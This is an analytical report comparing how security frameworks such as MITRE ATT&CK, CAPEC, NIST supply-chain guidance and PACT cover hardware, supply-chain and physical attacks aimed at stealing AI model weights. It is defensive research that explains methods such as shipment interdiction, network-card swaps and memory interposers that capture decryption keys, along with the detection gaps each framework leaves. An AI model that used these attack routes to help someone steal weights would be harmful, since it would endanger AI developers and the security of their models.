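Pre-OS Boot (T1542) covers code that runs before the operating system. Attackers use such code mainly to keep their access. The first of its five sub-techniques, System Firmware, is about the program that starts the main processor. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) lists three pieces of malware that altered this program: LoJax, Mebromi and a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) from the Italian company Hacking Team. Until April 2026, the second tactic in this row of the table would have been Defense Evasion, which MITRE then split into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

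The Component Firmware technique covers firmware in other parts, on Linux, Windows and macOS. MITRE gives two examples. The Cyclops Blink malware altered firmware on devices such as WatchGuard firewalls, and Equation, a group that researchers widely link to the NSA, could overwrite the firmware on some hard drives. ATT&CK includes Equation because a public report described it, although MITRE does not accept the leaked papers about the NSA's interceptions as evidence. Neither example involves a BMC, and MITRE does not list iLOBleed, the malware in HPE's management controllers.

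MITRE gives the most examples for Bootkit, the technique of changing the startup code on a drive instead of in a firmware chip. MITRE names APT28, APT41, BOOTRASH, Carberp, FinFisher, Lazarus Group, ROCKBOOT, TrickBot and WhisperGate.

The remaining two sub-techniques concern network equipment. ROMMONkit is a malicious version of the program that starts a Cisco device, and MITRE lists no cases of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1542.005 TFTP Boot* describes the other, in which an attacker makes a device load an altered operating system from a server each time it starts.

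The detection advice for all of these is mostly to watch for someone changing the code. For system firmware, for example, defenders should look for update tools run by people outside the IT department, unauthorized uploads to routers, and changes that don't match an official update. That works against an intruder who alters firmware over the network, but if the server arrived with altered firmware, the owner's logs contain no record of the change.

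MITRE's *Firmware Corruption* (2019) describes sabotage in which attackers overwrite firmware so that a machine can't start. Bad Rabbit installed an altered startup program that kept machines from starting normally, and a TrickBot malware module could erase system firmware. The security company Glexia reports that by May 2026 MITRE had linked the entry to destructive attacks on Polish energy infrastructure. Defenders should watch for unexpected firmware changes and for the tools that make them. The entry matters more to operators worried about disruption than to those worried about theft.

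### USB drives

The evidence is much stronger for USB drives. MITRE's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2017) lists 28 procedure examples. Most are malware that copies itself onto any drive connected to an infected computer, then spreads when someone plugs that drive in elsewhere. Several involve isolated networks. APT28's CHOPSTICK malware, for example, used files on USB sticks to pass data and commands to and from machines with no internet connection.

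MITRE recommends turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a drive, and restricting or banning removable drives. Defenders should look for programs that run from a drive soon after someone connects it. This guidance covers only Windows, while AI servers usually run Linux.

MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020) covers carrying data out on a physical device, and is the entry closest to someone leaving a data center with a copied model. Its USB sub-technique has seven examples: Agent.btz, Machete, Mustang Panda, Remsec, SPACESHIP, Tropic Trooper and USBStealer. Most collected documents and other files, while Agent.btz collected information about the infected computer, and none involved someone copying terabytes.

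MITRE advises defenders to look for a newly connected USB device followed by large or sensitive file transfers. The size of model weights should make their theft easier to catch this way. At 1 gigabyte per second, which is fast for a portable drive, copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 26 minutes, and someone who responded to an alert quickly enough could stop the thief before the copy finished. The same alert would help little against the theft of a 32-byte key, unless the system flagged the file as sensitive.

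### What the industrial catalog adds

MITRE has a separate section of ATT&CK for industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories. This section has 78 techniques in version 20, fewer than the Enterprise section, but it identifies the types of equipment at risk and includes more about people who bring things on site.

MITRE's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2020), the industrial version of the USB entry, warns that suppliers and contractors may unknowingly carry in an infected drive. In one of its two named examples, operators at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found malware on a computer with no internet connection and on 18 removable drives. Plant officials suspected that someone had brought in one of the programs, Conficker, by accident. The other example is Stuxnet. Accounts of that attack conflict, and MITRE says only that an insider or a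 third party may have brought in the drive.

One of MITRE's detection rules looks for a new device on a network switch port immediately after someone has had physical access to the site. To limit false alarms, the rule would trigger an alert only if the device also broke the site's access rules and something else suspicious followed, and it would ignore approved maintenance. An AI data center could apply the rule by comparing its door records with its switch logs, and this might expose a device like the one in the Indonesian bank. A dishonest technician could still connect a device during approved maintenance without triggering an alert.

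The industrial section also has a newer firmware technique. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) gives four examples for system firmware, all from attacks on industrial equipment:

- In Ukraine in 2015, attackers overwrote firmware on communication devices in the electric power system.
- Triton could change the firmware running in a safety controller's memory.
- In the FrostyGoop incident, attackers installed an older version of a device's firmware.
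- In Poland in 2025, attackers corrupted the firmware of remote control units so that they restarted over and over.

MITRE lists 13 mitigations here, compared with three for system firmware in the Enterprise section. They include accepting only signed firmware and comparing its hash with a trusted value before installing it. For detection, MITRE also advises comparing the firmware with an inventory of approved versions after the device restarts, much as attestation does for a server.

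Y-Security's *T0862 Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), a copy of MITRE's industrial entry on supply chains, describes a real case of counterfeit pressure transmitters bearing the logo of the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa. Customers received them as genuine, and they were almost impossible to tell from the real product. Counterfeiters usually want money, so the case is poor evidence of espionage, but it shows that fake equipment can get past an industrial buyer.

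## Why do models of network intrusion fit these attacks badly?

The kill chain and ATT&CK mainly describe intruders who work through the victim's network. Some hardware attacks become network intrusions partway through, and both frameworks describe them well from that point on. In others, the attacker never uses the network.

Two hypothetical attacks on an AI developer illustrate the difference. In the tables below, "described" means a stage or tactic, as ordinarily defined, covers the step. "Poor fit" means an analyst would have to stretch a definition or change the order of events, and "missing" means the model has no stage or tactic for the step.

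### A server altered in transit

In the interdiction, a foreign intelligence service finds out when the developer's next server will ship. Its staff divert the shipment, add an implant and send the server on. The developer installs the server. Weeks later, the implant contacts a computer that the service controls, and the service's hackers use the implant to explore the network and steal the weights.

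| Step | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the developer ordered and how it will travel | Described: reconnaissance | Described: Reconnaissance |
| Build an implant that fits the server | Poor fit: weaponization, but without an exploit | Described: Resource Development |
| Divert the shipment and open the box | Missing | Poor fit: MITRE names interdiction without explaining it |
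| Add the implant and repack the server | Poor fit: installation, but before delivery | Described: Initial Access |
| Let the carrier deliver the server | Poor fit: delivery, but by the buyer's own supplier | Poor fit: Initial Access, but the attacker does nothing |
| Wait for the developer to turn on the server, which starts the implant | Poor fit: exploitation, but without a software flaw | Described: Persistence |
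| Make contact through the implant | Described: command and control | Described: Command and Control |
| Explore the network and steal the weights | Described: actions on objectives | Described: Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection and Exfiltration |

The kill chain describes three of the eight steps and ATT&CK describes six. These totals depend on how the attack is divided into steps, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, an analyst could treat the altered server as the weapon and adding the implant as weaponization. That would put the stages back in order but leave the installation stage empty, because the implant is already in place when the server arrives.

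### A key read from memory

In the burglary, an intruder enters a data center with a copied badge and opens a server that does not encrypt its memory. The intruder turns the server off and fits an interposer to its memory. When the server restarts, it reloads the model, and the interposer records the decryption key. The intruder then leaves with a backup drive that holds the encrypted weights.

| Step | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK |
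|---|---|---|
| Study the site and its guards | Described: reconnaissance | Described: Reconnaissance |
| Enter the building with a copied badge | Missing | Missing |
| Get through the inner doors to the server | Missing | Missing |
| Open the server and fit the interposer | Poor fit: installation, but without malware | Poor fit: Hardware Additions, but not to get into a network |
| Record the key | Poor fit: actions on objectives, but with earlier stages skipped | Poor fit: Credential Access, but by reading electrical signals |
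| Carry out the drive | Poor fit: actions on objectives, but by hand | Poor fit: Exfiltration, but without copying any files |

Both tools describe only the first of the six steps. ATT&CK fit the interdiction better because half of that attack happens on the developer's computers and network, whereas the burglar never logs in to anything.

### The order of events

Hutchins and colleagues reason that an analyst who detects one stage of the kill chain can assume the earlier stages succeeded and work backward to find out how.

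If the developer's security team noticed the altered server contacting an unknown address and followed the kill chain, it would look for a backdoor, then for the exploit used to install it, and then for the email, website or USB drive that delivered the exploit. It would find no such delivery. The best evidence would be in a freight company's records and on packaging that someone probably threw away weeks earlier. Hutchins and colleagues warn that defenders who can't reconstruct a delivery can't hope to block the same attacker's next one.

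Defenders collect "indicators" from each attempt to catch attackers who reuse their tools. The paper defines an indicator as any information that objectively describes an intrusion, which could include a replaced seal on a crate, but its examples are things like internet addresses, email addresses and file hashes. A buyer might also receive only one altered server in many years, and would then have nothing to compare it with unless other victims shared their findings.

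The kill chain fits these attacks badly because of its particular stages and the defenses listed for them. Models with stages can describe attacks outside networks, and Hutchins and colleagues cite earlier ones for roadside bombs and malicious insiders. Their main practical claim, that defenders can stop an attack by breaking any one step, also holds for the interdiction. The developer could hide the server's destination, reject a box with a damaged seal, or block the implant's first message if it travels over the developer's network.

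The order of an attack's steps is much less of a problem for ATT&CK. McGrath, Scott and Slone (2023) point out in *Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* that ATT&CK's tactics can occur in any order and that an attack need not include all of them. They wrote the study for CISA at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

### Delivery by a trusted supplier

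Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as an attacker using a payload to "breach a trusted boundary". In the interdiction, the attacker doesn't have to breach it, because people doing their normal jobs carry the implant across. The developer's carrier brings it to the building, and the developer's staff plug it in.

The fact that altered hardware arrives from trusted suppliers can't fully explain the poor fit, because corrupted software does too, and ATT&CK covers that in detail. ATT&CK also includes altered hardware, but in much less detail. None of the five procedure examples in its general entry on supply chain compromise mentions altered hardware, and the entry's three detection rules, one each for Windows, Linux and macOS, all start with new or updated software.

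### Doors and people on site

Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK focuses on how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". Physical entry to a data center is outside that scope. A dishonest technician is arguably outside it too, not being an external adversary, although many of ATT&CK's techniques would still apply if the technician misused a company login.

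McGrath and colleagues found that physical actions are rare in ATT&CK and that it covers attacks combining physical and digital steps in only a few cases. They reviewed 13 existing methods, including ATT&CK, and interviewed security analysts. None of the methods fully met the need for a catalog of physical attacks. Some covered only one type of site, such as chemical plants or military buildings, and others rated a building's defenses without describing what attackers do.

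Many of ATT&CK's tactics would need only small changes to cover physical attacks. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the goal of Initial Access from getting into a network to getting into a facility, and having Credential Access cover keys and locks instead of account names and passwords. They also suggest adding actions taken after the attack, such as escaping without being identified, because these matter more to a burglar than to a hacker in another country.

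Definitions that classify an attack by the action that directly causes the harm become awkward when the target is a model's weights. An interdiction that ends with hackers copying data over a network is a cyber attack with physical steps along the way. If a burglar takes a drive, that would probably count as a physical attack, even though the developer loses the same weights. A company that divided responsibility this way might leave burglary to its guards, who are unlikely to recognize an interposer.

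ATT&CK also has few categories for what someone does after reaching the machine. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched ATT&CK's techniques to VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents. It links three VERIS categories to Hardware Additions:

- physical access, for example at a keyboard or through a cable
- tampering with hardware
- development of a physical device, such as a card skimmer

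The center describes these as related to the technique, without claiming that they mean the same thing. But a security team that kept only the ATT&CK label could no longer tell whether an intruder had used a keyboard or altered a circuit board.

### Theft without a command channel

The kill chain puts command and control before theft. A burglar standing at the server doesn't need that stage, because they can control the attack by hand. An accomplice might give instructions by phone, but the call wouldn't pass through the developer's computers.

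McGrath and colleagues mark command and control as not applicable when they adapt ATT&CK's tactics to physical attacks. This goes a little too far, since the computer planted in the Indonesian bank needed a command channel even though someone had carried it in. The need for a channel depends on whether the attacker stays with the equipment or leaves a device behind.

Again, this is mainly a problem with the kill chain, since an analyst using ATT&CK can leave the tactic out. But defenders who rely on catching outgoing connections will miss a drive carried out in someone's bag, whichever model they use.

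### What the operating system doesn't record

MITRE's detection rules for Hardware Additions all start when the operating system records a new device. A passive interposer doesn't identify itself to the computer, so none of the rules would trigger.

Altered parts that the computer does recognize can also escape detection. *Supply Chain Cyber Threats*, a leaked page from Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, explains that a modern network card can read and write the computer's memory directly. An altered card could therefore steal data without the operating system or security software detecting it. The page adds that a swapped power supply would be very hard to detect, because these parts have standard sizes and staff often replace them.

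Other records could still expose both attacks. The burglar had to shut down a server, which its operators would normally notice, and a door system would have logged the copied badge. Separate monitoring equipment could catch a card that sent stolen data over the developer's network. Much of the evidence that hardware attacks leave is in door logs, camera footage and maintenance records, which ATT&CK's rules for company networks seldom use.

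Strom and colleagues say that an entry should state when detection may not be possible. The entry for Hardware Additions has no such warning about passive devices, so a reader could easily assume that its rules apply to every device it covers.

### Attacks that rarely become public

MITRE depends on published reports and outside contributors, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of known incidents never become public. MITRE also refuses to use leaked material, which narrows the evidence further.

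This explains why the hardware entries have so few examples, but it explains less well why some techniques have no entry. Altered hardware has an entry despite having no examples. MITRE's rules also allow techniques known only from published research, so MITRE could add an entry for reading keys from a memory bus, based on the attacks of 2025. It may consider the technique too unlikely, or no one may have proposed it.

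The shortage of examples can still distort a defender's priorities. Strom and colleagues advise defenders to review reports of how attackers have used each technique. A team that ranked techniques by their number of examples would put USB drives far above altered hardware. That ranking may be sensible for a shop or a small bank, but it could mislead a developer worried about foreign intelligence services, because the number of known examples depends partly on how well those services keep secrets.

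### Coverage charts and test exercises

MITRE said in February 2026 that ATT&CK's users range from small organizations to the top ten Fortune 500 companies. Security teams often use it to make coverage charts, coloring in each technique they can detect or block. Strom and colleagues suggest using it to find gaps in an organization's defenses and to compare security products before buying one.

The current version of MITRE ATT&CK lists 706 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking company networks. A developer that could detect all of them except altered hardware would cover 99.9 percent of the list. If it missed all seven physical and hardware entries in the previous section's table, it would still cover 99 percent. The list has no entry for entering a building, so a developer could cover 100 percent of it even if its building were unlocked.

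A colored box can also make a company look better protected than it is. *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists System Guard Secure Launch, a Windows 11 feature, as a defense against altered hardware. The feature uses Intel hardware to bring a computer into a trusted state soon after it starts. The center's page on supply chain compromise in general rates the feature's protection as "significant". Its separate mapping for the CRI Profile, a set of security requirements for financial companies, lists hardware integrity checking as a mitigation for the technique.

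These ratings are defensible for altered startup code, and the center's comments explain what the Windows feature does. But the feature would not detect a radio soldered to the board, and AI servers usually run Linux. The box for altered hardware on a chart would be the same color whether the company had inspected its servers or only turned on a Windows setting.

Test exercises can leave out the same routes. Security teams often use Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that each imitate one ATT&CK technique. In a third-party copy that is probably several years old, cyberbuff's *T1195.003* lists no tests for altered hardware, and cyberbuff's *T1052* lists none for carrying data out on a physical device. A developer could pass every test in that copy and learn nothing about either risk.

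The library discloses these gaps, though, and a short program could not easily imitate a courier opening a crate. Human testers can do more. Many red teams already plug in devices, and testers could also try to enter the building or remove a drive.

The way people commonly use ATT&CK charts could plausibly lead them to overlook hardware routes, but there is no published case of attackers stealing data through such a route that the victim missed because its chart looked complete. No published study seems to have measured how often the charts mislead their users. McGrath and colleagues based their criticism on existing methods and interviews, not on breach records.

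### The case for ATT&CK's narrow scope

MITRE built ATT&CK for defenders who work from the records of computers and network equipment. Strom and colleagues say that it is not a checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic. MITRE is hardly to blame if a company treats it as a complete list of threats, but the warning doesn't help an AI developer whose managers or auditors already do.

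The rule about evidence also has benefits. Strom and colleagues want to avoid theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because the techniques are too difficult or not useful enough. Researchers publish many hardware attacks that work only in a laboratory, and a catalog that included them all would be much less useful to most companies. McGrath and colleagues also want a physical catalog to be based on reliable public sources and to exclude "science fiction", although they would include feasible events as well as observed ones.

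Supporters of ATT&CK can also point out that most physical attacks lead to behavior it already covers, and the record largely supports this. The Sumitomo Mitsui hackers installed software, the DarkVishnya thieves searched the banks' networks, and the NSA's implants in Syria had to contact their controllers. A security team that missed the physical step in these cases would have had later chances to catch the attacker.

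An attacker who steals a key from a memory bus may still need to use the network. If the burglar had taken an attestation key and used it to request the weights' key from the developer's key management system, that system could have logged the request. The burglar avoided this by taking the drive. The robbers at C I Host also had no need to log in, because they took whole servers. A physical attack is least likely to involve the network when the attacker can take everything at once, such as an unencrypted checkpoint on a removable drive.

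Defenders can also add to ATT&CK. PACT, the Physical Access & Control Taxonomy, is a community project that applies ATT&CK's format to break-ins, and its developers say it meets the requirements set out by McGrath and colleagues. Its 37 techniques fall under 12 tactics, which do not include command and control. PACT's *Tactics Overview* defines Lateral Movement as moving through a building or campus, and Exfiltration as leaving the premises. A team can load PACT into the same software it uses to color in ATT&CK charts.

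| Step in the burglary | Closest entry in PACT |
|---|---|
| Enter with a copied badge | Clone Badge |
| Get through the inner doors | Cross Security Zone |
| Fit the interposer and record the key | None that fits well |
| Take the backup drive | Steal Removable Media |
| Leave the building | Exfiltrate via Entry Route |

PACT fills both gaps in ATT&CK's coverage of the burglary, but it does not solve the problem of the interposer. Its entry for a covert capture device is listed under tampering with electronic access controls, such as badge readers, and it has no entry for interdiction.

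ATT&CK's format can hold more about hardware than MITRE has put into it. SPARTA is a similar catalog for spacecraft, and its *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022) has an entry for altered hardware that specifically includes custom and programmable chips. CAPEC, MITRE's separate list of attack patterns, comes closer to describing the interdiction. In one CAPEC pattern, a system works normally after delivery but lets the attacker communicate with it remotely. In another, someone gains access to installed hardware and alters or replaces a part. Strom and colleagues refer readers to CAPEC for a fuller list of ways to attack software.

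### Why RAND wrote its own list

RAND chose not to use ATT&CK's structure for its 2024 catalog of attack vectors, although it says that ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems, influenced the list. It departed from both because it wanted to focus on the theft of model weights and avoid extra terminology that could confuse readers outside the security industry. RAND does not say that ATT&CK handles hardware badly, so its decision is not evidence for that criticism.

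RAND's list handles the burglary better than ATT&CK because the two have different goals. RAND groups attacks by the route an attacker takes, so breaking into a building has its own row whether or not the intruder ever uses a computer there. The list is less useful for working out what happens next or which records to check. A developer could use RAND's list to decide which routes to worry about and ATT&CK to plan how to detect an attacker who reaches the network, but would still have to add its own entry for interdiction.

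## Do frameworks built for supply chains and devices describe these attacks better?

Supply-chain and device frameworks describe hardware attacks in more detail than the kill chain or ATT&CK, but each covers only part of an attack. Suppose an AI developer orders servers that don't use confidential computing. While the servers are being shipped to the data center, agents of a foreign intelligence service open one and replace its network card with another that looks and works the same. Once the server is running, the new card reads the key to the weights from the server's memory and sends it to the intelligence service.

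### An entry that matches the case

CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is MITRE's list of 559 general ways to attack a system. Two of its branches cover hardware. The supply-chain branch (*CAPEC-437*) contains eight broad patterns, including modification during manufacture and manipulation during distribution. The physical-security branch (*CAPEC-514*) contains seven, including physical theft and bypassing physical security, so CAPEC covers burglary, which ATT&CK leaves out. Hardware integrity attacks belong to both branches.

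The card swap falls under manipulation during distribution, where MITRE's *CAPEC-522* matches it almost exactly. In MITRE's example, someone intercepts a system during shipment and replaces a card that does mathematical calculations. The new card does the same job, but it also lets the attacker communicate with the system remotely. MITRE divides the attack into four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a component to replace.
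2. They find a place, such as a warehouse, where they can reach the system between the manufacturer and the buyer.
3. They test the replacement on a system they have bought.
4. They make the swap.

ATT&CK names shipment interdiction but doesn't break it down like this. CAPEC also has separate patterns for swaps at other times.

| When someone swaps the card | CAPEC pattern | What the attacker needs |
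|---|---|---|
| During assembly | CAPEC-520 | Access to the assembly site or its supply of parts |
| During shipment | CAPEC-522 | Access after the system leaves the manufacturer and before the buyer installs it |
| In a warehouse, or on the system itself | CAPEC-531 | Access to the system or to the place where an integrator keeps parts |
| During a repair or upgrade | CAPEC-534 | A way to force or trick the owner into replacing a good part |

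The boundaries are not always clear. Until 2015 the title of MITRE's *CAPEC-531* described a swap after installation, but in its example the attacker alters a badge reader in a warehouse, before anyone installs it. A network card swapped in a freight company's warehouse could arguably fit either CAPEC-522 or CAPEC-531. The badge reader example still shows how supply-chain tampering can prepare for a burglary, because the attacker later uses the altered reader to walk into the victim's building.

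MITRE rates all four patterns low in likelihood and high in severity, so the ratings can't help a buyer decide whether to spend money on monitoring the factory, the truck or the repair shop.

MITRE links CAPEC-520, CAPEC-522 and CAPEC-531 to the same ATT&CK entry, the one for altered hardware. An analyst can therefore move easily from CAPEC to ATT&CK, but the ATT&CK label doesn't show when the hardware was altered. An investigator would need to know that to decide whether to question the manufacturer, the carrier or the integrator.

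### Where the entry came from

CAPEC-522 derives from a report for the US Department of Defense. *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013) describes 41 attack patterns for inserting malicious hardware, software, firmware or information into a military system before or during its use. Each pattern has 12 attributes, including who carries out the attack, how, at what point in the supply chain and for what purpose.

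One of these patterns, A2, has nearly the same wording as CAPEC-522. Miller based A2 on a NIST list of representative threats and an earlier MITRE catalog, and cited no real incident. MITRE added CAPEC-522 in June 2014, a month after Greenwald published the NSA's account of its interceptions, but the entry's references don't include that account. The entry describes a real method well but gives no evidence that anyone has used it.

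The agreement between the two catalogs is also weak evidence, because Miller built on CAPEC's existing supply-chain patterns and MITRE then cited Miller's report in new patterns.

Miller was writing about weapons and other military systems, and the pattern needs some changes to fit the theft of model weights. It lists disruption and corruption as the attacker's goals but not disclosure, which is the purpose of stealing a key. It also leaves out the period when the system is in use, so it wouldn't cover a card swapped on its way back from repair. Another of Miller's patterns does cover malware in a replacement server motherboard.

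Miller's report also excludes attacks on support systems, such as a company's shipping and receiving software. A defender who followed that scope strictly would study the swap but might miss the kind of hacking that preceded one of the NSA's interceptions.

MITRE recommends vetted couriers, tamper-evident packaging and inspection on arrival as defenses. Miller also listed "acquirer anonymity", or hiding who the buyer is, which CAPEC-522 does not include. Cisco tried this in 2015 by sending routers to false addresses.

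MITRE appears to have stopped updating CAPEC. According to MITRE's *News & Events*, version 3.9 came out in January 2023, and the last news item is from that March. In early December 2026 the MITRE site still showed version 3.9. CAPEC's links to ATT&CK date from version 12 of that catalog, which has since reached version 20. MITRE's *CAPEC-439*, the broader pattern on distribution, still cites a 2021 draft of NIST's supply-chain guidance instead of the final version.

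The list's age matters little here, because swapping a card in a truck works much as it did in 2014. It matters more for attacks on confidential computing, because the list predates TEE.fail and the related attacks of 2025.

### Managing the purchase

CAPEC cites a draft of NIST's SP 800-161 Revision 1 (2022), *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*. Unlike CAPEC, which classifies what an attacker does, the NIST guidance classifies what an organization should do. It divides that work among three levels, which the developer in this case could apply as follows.

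| Level | Who acts | What they could do about the card |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Senior executives | Decide that hardware tampering is a serious risk and pay for inspections |
| Mission and business process | Managers of programs and purchasing | Write secure shipping and tamper-evident packaging into contracts |
| Operational | The people who run individual systems | Check the seals, the card and its firmware before connecting the server |

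The division is useful because technicians can't inspect a card properly if the purchasing department never obtained a description of the genuine one.

Several of NIST's controls apply directly to the swap. The provenance control requires an organization to record where components came from, who has held them and what has changed. Others cover tamper protection, inspection and the authenticity of parts. NIST's control on supply-chain operations security covers protecting information such as what the organization is buying and how it will use it, so it addresses the theft of purchasing information, which CAPEC-522 largely omits.

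NIST also provides sample threat scenarios, in which an organization describes a threat, estimates its likelihood and impact, chooses countermeasures and estimates the remaining risk. The scenarios include a foreign government's influence over a supplier, counterfeit telecommunications parts, and malicious code inserted by an insider. The counterfeit scenario is the closest to the card swap, but its parts come from an untrustworthy seller. The developer bought a genuine card from an honest seller, so buying only from authorized dealers would not have prevented the swap.

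The controls also largely let each organization decide how thoroughly to inspect hardware. One company might only check the seals, while another might X-ray the card and read its firmware. Both could report that they inspect incoming hardware, but only the second would have much chance of catching a good counterfeit.

### Scoring the supplier

MITRE's System of Trust helps a buyer judge whether to trust a supplier, product or service. The *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025) contains 701 risk factors and 1,363 measures, which are mostly yes-or-no questions. Some have little to do with spies, such as whether the supplier has a junk credit rating or pays its bills late.

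System of Trust arranges risks in a hierarchy. An analyst investigating the network card would start with risks to supplies and go to malicious taint, or deliberate tampering. That category includes risks in logistics and transportation, packaging, facilities and maintenance. The analyst would then answer questions about the individual risk factors. Unlike ATT&CK, System of Trust has a separate category for transport.

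Another category covers suppliers' links to foreign intelligence services. In principle, customers could have used it to identify Crypto AG as a risk, but few could have known about the link, because the CIA kept its ownership of the company secret for decades.

In MITRE's *System of Trust Framework*, a buyer selects the questions that suit the purchase and collects evidence for each answer. A formula then combines the answers into a score, using weights the buyer can adjust.

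MITRE's *SoT Assessment* describes showing the risk score of an unfinished assessment as a range, so that it doesn't look more certain than it is. Suppose the buyer has ten equally weighted questions about transport, and each problem adds 10 points to a score out of 100. If the first six answers reveal one problem, the final score will be between 10 and 50, depending on the other four answers.

Averaging can also hide a serious problem. In the example, a final risk score of 10 out of 100 would be badly misleading if the one problem is that the carrier can't say where the server was for two days. MITRE's *Scoring Risk* acknowledges that many harmless findings can dilute a serious one, and says that the scoring must not hide a risk that is critical to the buyer. MITRE also keeps the main risk areas separate, because a supplier's healthy finances don't make up for tainted goods.

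A high score would not show that anyone had swapped the card. The score is also not a probability, although MITRE calls the method a "probabilistic risk assessment". In *Supply Chain Attacks*, a 2022 talk about CAPEC and System of Trust, Martin said the field has no statistics on which to base probabilities. The project was therefore moving from multiplying probability by impact toward evidence that a risk is absent or under control.

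### What the card can do once installed

EMB3D, another MITRE project, covers threats to embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment. Baseboard management controllers and network cards with their own processors are examples. The user lists a device's properties, and EMB3D gives the resulting threats and ways to reduce them. MITRE still maintains it and released version 2.0.2 in June 2026.

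ORSHIN's *Physical Threat Model* lists EMB3D entries that would apply here. One covers hardware that may load firmware for its peripheral chips without checking it. Another covers chips that share memory, where one chip may read or change data without permission, which is how the altered card gets the key. A third covers intercepting data on the connection to external memory, and it describes the interposer in the hypothetical burglary better than anything in ATT&CK or PACT.

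EMB3D is less useful for explaining how the card got into the server, because its threats are based on the device's design, not on the route someone used to alter it. It suits engineers designing a safer server, but an investigator would need something else.

MITRE has also built a catalog closer to ATT&CK's format, the *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix*, which it officially announced in January 2026. The matrix lists 218 techniques under 13 tactics. MITRE says it includes theoretical techniques and laboratory demonstrations as well as known weaknesses, but it gives no specific advice on countermeasures.

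The *Hardware Threat Landscape and Good Practice Guide* (2017), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that research and good practice focused on the main processor's firmware and barely covered network card firmware. The guide excluded supply-chain security from its scope, so it would have covered an altered card but not the security of its shipment.

### When the server reaches the building

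PACT, the community catalog of break-in techniques, is useful for this case only if the swap happens on the developer's property, for example while the crate sits on a loading dock overnight. SlashSec's *Techniques and Procedures Overview* lists PACT's entries, which include getting in through loading docks and mail rooms, exploiting weak delivery procedures, and making a fake vendor ID card. A guard could use these entries to find gaps in how the site receives equipment.

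PACT covers little of what the intruder does with the server. Its entry for planting a surveillance device covers microphones, cameras and other recorders, but not altered computer parts. It describes theft better, with an entry for the removal of servers and other storage systems, as happened in the robbery at C I Host.

### Counting the effort

The frameworks discussed so far give little idea of how hard the swap would be. European certification bodies have a method for estimating the difficulty of an attack, which laboratories use when testing products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security certification. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) applies the method to devices with protective enclosures, such as payment terminals, smart meters and hardware security modules, which store encryption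 keys.

The laboratory scores an attack on six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and the window of opportunity. It scores them once for identification, which means working out the attack and showing that it works, and again for exploitation, which means repeating the attack on another device with the instructions from the first phase. The final score is the sum of the two totals.

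The following scores for the network card are illustrative. They assume that the service designs the card itself and that the card can find the key without further help.

| Factor | Identification: designing and testing the card | Points | Exploitation: swapping it in transit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month of work | 5 | Several hours | 2 |
| Expertise | Experts in more than one field | 5 | A skilled technician | 1 |
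| Knowledge | Restricted technical documents | 2 | Public information | 0 |
| Samples | Two working servers | 3 | One working server | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Standard | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, in the service's own workshop | 0 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Total | | 18 | | 10 |

The total is 28. If this were the easiest attack on the server, the server would be rated as resistant to attackers with "moderate" potential, which covers scores from 25 to 34.5. A score of 35 or more would put it in the highest band, and a score below 14 would earn no rating.

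RAND's scale would give the same operation a single grade, probably OC4, because it needs several kinds of specialist and a state's ability to divert a shipment. The points show more clearly where the effort goes. Experts have to design the card, but a technician can make the swap in a few hours. The service pays for the design once and can then use it against every buyer of the same server.

Under the point system, once a certification body decides that an attack method is well established, the laboratory can no longer give points for the time and expertise spent developing it. In this example, that could remove up to 10 points and lower the total to 18, two bands below the top one. RAND's 2024 scores, by contrast, stay the same until someone revises them.

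Price changes can still make the points out of date. The Joint Interpretation Library classes protocol analyzers, which record signals between components, as specialized equipment that an attacker can't readily get because of its price or size. Yet the TEE.fail team recorded such signals cheaply. According to the library, its equipment lists will need revision from time to time to reflect such changes.

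RAND's scale describes the attacker's situation better. The point system assumes that the attacker can obtain the product, which is reasonable for a payment terminal. In an interdiction, however, the attacker needs the particular server going to a particular developer, and the system gives no points for finding out when it ships, persuading customs officers to help, or risking a diplomatic scandal. RAND's scores account for at least some of this because they include the attacker's willingness to go ahead.

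The two methods share a rule about combining steps. A laboratory may not score each step of an attack separately and add the results, because that would count the same tools and skills more than once. Multiplying RAND's scores would cause a similar error.

Laboratories use the points method to test how a product behaves in operation, so applying it to a server in transit also takes it beyond its usual use. The method would better suit the hardware security module that holds the developer's keys. A buyer could ask for that module's certificate and learn roughly how much effort the known attacks on the module would take.

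The Joint Interpretation Library warns that some tamper-evident stickers come off cleanly with just a hairdryer, while others are very difficult to remove without a trace. CAPEC-522 recommends tamper-evident seals for shipping without distinguishing between the two kinds, so a developer that follows it should also check how its seals perform in tests.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Unit of analysis | Evidence required | Physical entry | Transit | Firmware | Likelihood | Link to detection |
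|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | An intruder's technique | Reported use or published research | No | Named only | Yes | No | Detailed, mostly from computer records |
| CAPEC | A way to attack a system | No real case needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad labels such as "low" | Advice to inspect |
| SP 800-161 | An organization's practices | The organization's own assessment | Through controls | Through controls | Through controls | The organization estimates it | Inspection and tamper checks |
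| System of Trust | A supplier, product or service | Evidence for each answer | At the supplier's sites | Yes | As part of product risks | A weighted score, not a probability | Signs that a risk is present |
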